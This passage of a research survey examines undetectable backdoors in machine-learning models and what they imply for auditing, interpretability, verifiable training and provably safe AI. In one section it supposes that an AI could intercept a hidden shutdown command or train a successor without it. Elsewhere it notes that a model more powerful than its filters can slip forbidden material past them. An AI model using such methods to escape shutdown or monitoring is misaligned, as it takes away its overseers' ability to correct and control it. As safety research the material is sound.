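Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, $\varepsilon$ is just under $10^{-10}$, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. In the original tree, a random input goes that deep less than 1% of the time. The depths of the trigger's leaves in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 34, so if the depth is 16 or less in the original tree, it is 18 or more in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects the trigger.

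ARC calls such defences mechanistic and hoped to find more of them. Boolean formulas, built from AND and OR gates, seemed a natural next case. A defender might check whether the suspect input sends any gate a combination of signals that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. With four variables, let $f=x_4x_3$ (writing AND as multiplication and OR as $\vee$) and let

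$$f^*=\big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3 .$$

Multiplying out gives $x_1x_2x_3\vee x_4x_3$, which differs from $f$ only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. In the multiplied-out form with $n$ variables, the backdoor is easy to see because the first term is true for only one random input in $2^{n-1}$. In the nested form, every gate receives every combination of signals on at least one random input in eight, however many variables there are, so the trigger doesn't look unusual at any gate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it, but they have no general method for doing so.

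### How well the analogy holds

ARC doubts that retraining would work on a deceptive model. In the game, the trigger is random, so small samples will probably miss it. A deceptive model's bad behaviour would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. And if ordinary training produced the deception, training another model on the deceptive model's outputs could easily reproduce it. The same goes for other methods that pull a model towards more "normal" behaviour, since a common worry is that such methods favour deceptive strategies.

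The impossibility theorem is also an imperfect guide to ordinary trained networks, because its proof relies on an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. But researchers still struggle to understand how most trained networks work internally, so ARC takes seriously the possibility that training produces a looser kind of obfuscation.

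ARC responds to the theorem by arguing that developers can watch the whole training process as well as inspect the finished model. In the proof, a defender who had the original key could compute the right answer at $x^*$ and catch the trigger immediately. In a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor goes in.

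This is more of a research direction than a defence. The theorem's key is a short string, while the record of a training run is enormous, and nobody has proved that an efficient defender could find the relevant part. In his 2025 talk, Aaronson described a complexity theory question that Eric Neyman of ARC had formulated to capture part of the problem. Suppose some properties of a model are easy to compute only with the full record of its training. Is there always a digest of that record, about as long as the model itself, that is easy to produce and works just as well? Aaronson offered a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, where producing the digest seems to require factoring a large number.

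### Defences that need no detection

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. It averages the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. They proved that the averaged answer barely changes between any two inputs closer than some distance $\sigma$, even if the classifier comes from a malicious trainer. The user sets $\sigma$ through the amount of noise. An input altered by less than $\sigma$ to trigger the backdoor therefore gets nearly the same answer as the original. The averaged answers stay accurate if the true answers vary smoothly from one input to the next.

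The user has to know roughly how far triggers lie from the original inputs. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use larger changes or also modify the signature backdoor so that it tolerates noise. Adding more noise reduces accuracy, and enough of it makes the classifier useless on honest inputs.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024), Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two new coauthors point out that smoothing also fails when the trainer targets a particular person. The trainer can corrupt the answers for every input close to that person's while hardly changing overall accuracy, and averaging over those inputs then gives a stable wrong answer.

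Their own method also combines several answers, but each point where it queries the model looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average has to be right at most of those points, whatever the attacker has done near the target. The idea comes from 1980s work on faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition modulo $n$ is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can pick a random $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and have it add the results. All three calls are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost certain to be correct, even if the program always gets $x+y$ wrong when given $x$ and $y$ directly.

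This works only when the true answers have enough structure to relate one input to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove it for three kinds of task:

- If the truth is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the method produces an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input bits.
- If the truth is close to a linear function, it cleans up the answer to one input at a time, which is cheaper.
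- If the truth is close to a polynomial in several variables, it also works one input at a time.

None of this requires access to the weights. The assumptions are only about the task, so whether they hold does not depend on what the trainer did. A loan decision might well be close to a linear function of income and debts. Nobody has shown anything similar for recognising images or writing text, and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

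This setting is almost the reverse of ARC's, in which the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random. Here the task comes from nature and the attacker picks the input. The defender's goal is also easier. ARC's defender has to work out what the original function would have output on the suspect input. This defender only has to give an answer that is accurate on average and stays essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

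Removing a backdoor can also defeat a safety measure. Aaronson imagines developers hiding a shutdown command in a powerful AI so well that the AI can't find it in its own weights. The AI could still wrap itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. He leaves open how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by damaging its own abilities.

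### ARC's questions by 2026

Christiano and colleagues wanted a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their candidate, in Question 7.1, was the class of shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots is hard. Whether they are efficiently defendable still seems to be open in late 2026.

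ARC itself turned to the broader question of whether surprising behaviour in a network always has an explanation that someone could write down and check. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in February 2025, states a version for reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ input bits into $3n$ output bits without losing information. A circuit counts as surprising if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of them would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about $e^{-1024}$. The conjecture is that some efficient checker accepts a short explanation for every surprising circuit but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

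The connection to backdoors is indirect. ARC wants such explanations partly for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model's output looks good for a different reason than usual. This could detect an input that triggers deceptive behaviour. ARC wrote that if the conjecture were false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

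Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that networks with the surprising property would usually have it for some inscrutable reason. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), he and John Dunbar, a student at the University of Texas, worked out when the conjecture makes sense for random neural networks. Many random networks give almost the same output for every input, which makes the question pointless. For networks far wider than they are deep, this problem goes away only if the function each unit applies averages to zero on Gaussian inputs. The ordinary ReLU function doesn't, but subtracting a suitable constant fixes this. Dunbar and Aaronson didn't settle the conjecture.

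During 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives as predicting a network's outputs from its weights better than one could by running it on random inputs. Developers could then estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. The executive director's post *Returning to ARC* describes the aim as finding explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect and address misalignment.

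ARC's research plan still takes the obstacle from Theorem 5.5 into account. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes the agenda as of June 2026, an ARC staff member writes that studying a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. ARC therefore intends to watch training and record each new structure as it appears. The staff member, who stresses that these are personal views, adds that mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that probably nobody at ARC could spell out how it would work.

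## What does the result show about auditing, interpretability and provably safe AI?

Whatever tools the auditor uses, an audit of a finished model takes the model as input, runs for a feasible amount of time and returns a verdict. That makes it a test in the 2022 paper's sense, so the paper's definition of undetectability applies to it.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose a test $A$ reads all the weights of a model and either accepts it as clean or rejects it. Let $h$ come from honest training and $\tilde h$ from a trainer who has planted a white-box undetectable backdoor. If $A$ is efficient, then

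$$\Pr[A\text{ accepts }\tilde h]\ \ge\ \Pr[A\text{ accepts }h]-\text{negl},$$

where negl stands for a negligible quantity. A test that accepts 99% of honest models also accepts practically 99% of backdoored ones. If one trainer in fifty plants backdoors, a bank that buys only models that pass will still get a backdoored one about one time in fifty, the same as if it hadn't tested them.

The same argument applies to interpretability research, which studies a network's internals to work out how it reaches its answers. An efficient interpretability tool turns the weights into a report. If anyone could efficiently tell reports on backdoored models from reports on clean ones, the tool and the reader together would form an efficient test for backdoors, which the theorem rules out. The reports may still be correct about how the model treats ordinary loan applications.

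The inequality compares two acceptance rates but does not set the value of either. A test that rejects every random Fourier feature network never passes a backdoored one, but it is useless to a bank that wants a random Fourier feature network.

"Efficient" is also a broad standard, since it allows tests that take as much computation as the training did. If the training involved no randomness, an auditor with the data could repeat it and compare the weights, and any difference would reveal tampering. The CLWE backdoor is possible because honest training could have produced many different models.

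A bank can avoid the problem in several ways. It can insist on a simpler model, such as a decision tree with a few hundred leaves, and check every rule the tree could apply. It can examine suspicious inputs as they arrive, or process all inputs to disable triggers without having to find them. It can also ask for more than the model's weights.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access allows only queries, while white-box access adds the weights and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model's development, such as code, training data and internal test results. They argue that auditors of leading systems had mostly worked with black-box access and needed the other two kinds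 as well. They don't cite the 2022 paper, although its theorem on backdoors built with digital signatures would have strengthened their case against query-only audits.

The theorems give a finer scale:

| What the auditor has | What follows from the 2022 theorems |
|---|---|
| Answers to queries | No efficient test can certify a classifier as free of backdoors, however the trainer made it, if its inputs are long enough to hold a signature |
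| The weights as well | The signature verifier may be visible, but no efficient test can certify a random Fourier feature network |
| The training data and random numbers as well | The same limit for random Fourier feature networks |
| Proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, with random numbers the trainer did not choose | The trainer has no opportunity to plant either backdoor |

Outside-the-box access usually belongs in the third row. It gives an auditor the developer's account of the training, which is useful for finding mistakes, but no proof that the account is true.

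Later work by Goldwasser supports the first step up this scale. Vaikuntanathan's lecture slides, *Cryptography and AI*, describe a 2025 result by Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues about filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If the model is more powerful than the filters, it can get forbidden material past both. Oversight from outside the model is therefore not enough. Auditors need access to the weights, and the 2022 result shows that even this access may not be enough.

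The white-box rows of the table are less certain than they look. In the same slides, Vaikuntanathan, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, lists as an open question whether white-box undetectable backdoors for classifiers exist at all, and thanks Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn for highlighting it. His definition there also requires that flipping the output be hard without the key, a condition the CLWE backdoor seems to fail. He presumably has ordinary training in mind, since Kalavasis and colleagues had already given a construction for obfuscated networks.

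The inequality still holds despite this criticism, but undetected tampering matters less if outsiders can fool honestly trained networks just as easily. The case against auditing models by reading their weights now rests more on the later constructions, in which the key does give its holder an advantage but the honestly trained models have unusual features.

### Checking the training instead

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that clients could verify the training itself. The trainer would deliver the model with evidence that they had followed the agreed algorithm, and the client could check this evidence with far less work than the training took. A trainer who cheated would very probably fail the check. This would stop the signature backdoor, because the agreed algorithm doesn't add a signature verifier.

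It would not stop the CLWE backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers, which are all that Snoogle tampers with there. Since the client can't recognise tampered numbers by examining them, it needs assurance about where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get it:

- The client draws the random numbers and sends them to the trainer.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
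- A group of servers generates them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as the servers are not all dishonest.

In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. After all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them position by position, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings has a 1. If even one server chose its string at random, the combined string is random too, because the others had to commit before they could see it. (A server that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its string, so a real protocol needs a rule for that.)

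Goldwasser and colleagues saw two drawbacks to this approach. Producing the evidence takes considerably more work than the training alone, though they hoped the technology would mature. The more serious drawback, in their view, is that the approach only suits a client who needs computing power. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check the training against, and the researchers left that case to future work.

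Goldwasser made a similar argument at OpenAI's public forum in 2024. According to the summary in OpenAI's *On Trust* (2024), she preferred transparency and verification during training to audits afterwards, which may miss sophisticated attacks. She also acknowledged that cryptographic methods are hard to scale to large models.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which cites the 2022 paper, addresses a practical obstacle to checking a training run by repeating it. The same run can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so a checker may have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer could hide some tampering within them.

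In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) certify training runs of language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random sample of steps to check whether they follow the declared procedure. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long with this system. They compare it with a system based on full cryptographic proofs, which took up to a second per update on a model with only 10 million parameters.

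Liu and Sharma's method is meant to make published research easier to trust, and using it as a defence against backdoors would need care. The verifier must have the initial weights, which for a random Fourier feature network include the vectors $g_i$. The CLWE backdoor is impossible if the verifier drew these vectors, but if the trainer drew them and handed them over, the verifier, like the bank, cannot detect a backdoor.

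Spot checks are also better at catching repeated cheating than a single act. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed and nothing else would give the trainer away, a trainer who tampers with 500 steps escapes about 0.7% of the time ($0.99^{500}$), but one who swaps in different weights at a single step escapes 99% of the time. The fast version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running alongside the training.

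Even perfect verification would show only that the agreed procedure produced the model. If honestly trained random Fourier feature networks are easy for anyone to fool, the client would receive a fragile classifier with a valid proof of honest training. The proof would also be valid if ordinary training produced a deceptive model.

### A backdoor as an off-switch

Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI, discussed the result in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He said that some people had treated it as "kind of a lemon" because it seemed like bad news for interpretability. He said it can, in some sense, be cryptographically impossible to interpret everything a network does. This was known only for shallow networks, he added, though he found it plausible for deep ones.

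Aaronson proposed that developers use an undetectable backdoor as an off-switch. Its trigger, known only to humans, would make the AI shut down or accept human control. An AI with its own goals may have a strong incentive to disable any off-switch it can find, since being switched off would keep it from reaching them. It might suspect that the backdoor exists, but Aaronson expected that it could not remove the backdoor without recreating itself from scratch, and it might then lose other behaviours it wanted to keep.

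The 2022 theorems don't provide such a switch. The CLWE key only flips a yes-or-no answer, and an AI that saw one trigger beside the original input could work out the key. The language-model construction by Kalavasis and colleagues comes closer because a hidden message makes the model behave like a different one, but the construction requires the model to be obfuscated.

By December 2025 Aaronson had the more basic objection mentioned earlier, that a backdoor can be removable even if it is undetectable. For example, an AI that averaged its answers over noisy copies of each input might disable the switch without finding it. Some researchers are still pursuing the idea of such a switch. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Matt MacDermott pointed to a new paper by Williams and colleagues on shutting down misaligned AI agents with a password.

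Bogdanov and colleagues suggested a more modest constructive use, which is to prove who trained a model. Checking the proof takes only two queries to the model. Once the trainer reveals the secret, it can't serve as proof again. To avoid this, the trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that they know the secret without revealing it.

### Whether proofs can do what tests cannot

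The 2022 result bears on provably safe AI in two opposite ways, although two prominent papers on the subject do not cite it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that tests can reveal problems but never prove that there are none. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. A finite number of queries can always miss a rare failure, and the signature theorem supports their argument by showing that choosing the queries cleverly does not help.

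The white-box theorem also limits attempts to prove that a network has no backdoor. A program that reads a network's weights and searches for such a proof will always fail on backdoored networks, because no valid proof exists for them. If the program is efficient, checking whether it finds a proof is an efficient test for backdoors, so the inequality implies that the program also fails on nearly all honest networks. A better theorem prover would not avoid this unless it could also solve CLWE.

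This also shows a gap in one of Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, a system whose safety has no proof must have a flaw, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Even a very capable attacker may also be unable to exploit a flaw. With the signature backdoor, the attacker would have to forge a signature to find a trigger.

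Their plan mostly avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require proofs about arbitrary networks. They expect that most proven systems won't be neural networks, whose insides look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would write ordinary code together with its proof, or extract a program from a trained network, and people would run that program in place of the network. The proof would cover every input, including any that trigger a backdoor. If the extracted program contained a backdoor that violated the specification, it could not have a valid proof.

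The hard part is then writing the specification. A bank can easily write "never lend more than ten times the applicant's income" as a formal rule, but it would struggle to do the same for "lend to the right people". A backdoor that got the bank to approve a doubtful loan within the income limit would break only the second rule.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking a system's outputs against a specification, using a model of how the world works. A backdoor in the AI could then do only the kinds of harm that the specification or the world model failed to rule out. But if developers trained a network to serve as the world model, or bought one, they would have to ask whether that network had a backdoor too.

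The failure of testing is therefore a good reason to build a system along with its proof, but it gives little hope of proving that a finished network has no backdoor. The theorem doesn't rule out an honest trainer supplying a proof with the network, since the trainer may know things about how it was trained that its weights don't reveal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that formal verification and related methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

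### Models trained in good faith

An interpretability researcher could reply that the theorem is about a trainer who deliberately hides a backdoor. Most developers have no such aim, and the theorem gives no reason to think their models would be hard to inspect. If a developer draws the random numbers honestly, they have only a negligible chance of forming the CLWE pattern.

Computer scientists also knew before 2022 that some questions about networks are intractable in the worst case. Aaronson's example is whether any input makes a given network output 1. This question is NP-hard, so no efficient method answers it for every network unless P equals NP. Interpretability researchers had reason to carry on, because the hardest networks might be strange ones that nobody would train. The 2022 paper weakens that reassurance by showing how to produce hard cases on demand that look exactly like the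 output of a standard algorithm, although someone must still produce them deliberately.

The reply works well for a developer inspecting its own model. A tool that often finds harmful mechanisms in ordinary networks is worth having, even if a cryptographer could defeat it. The reply is weaker for outside audits, which exist partly because developers may have reasons to mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's queries in advance can change the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Even an honest developer may have built on someone else's model, or employ someone who can tamper with the random number generator.

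Deceptive alignment fits neither case, because the developer is honest and the fault comes from training. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training can hide a behaviour as thoroughly as a cryptographer can, which is a question about real networks.
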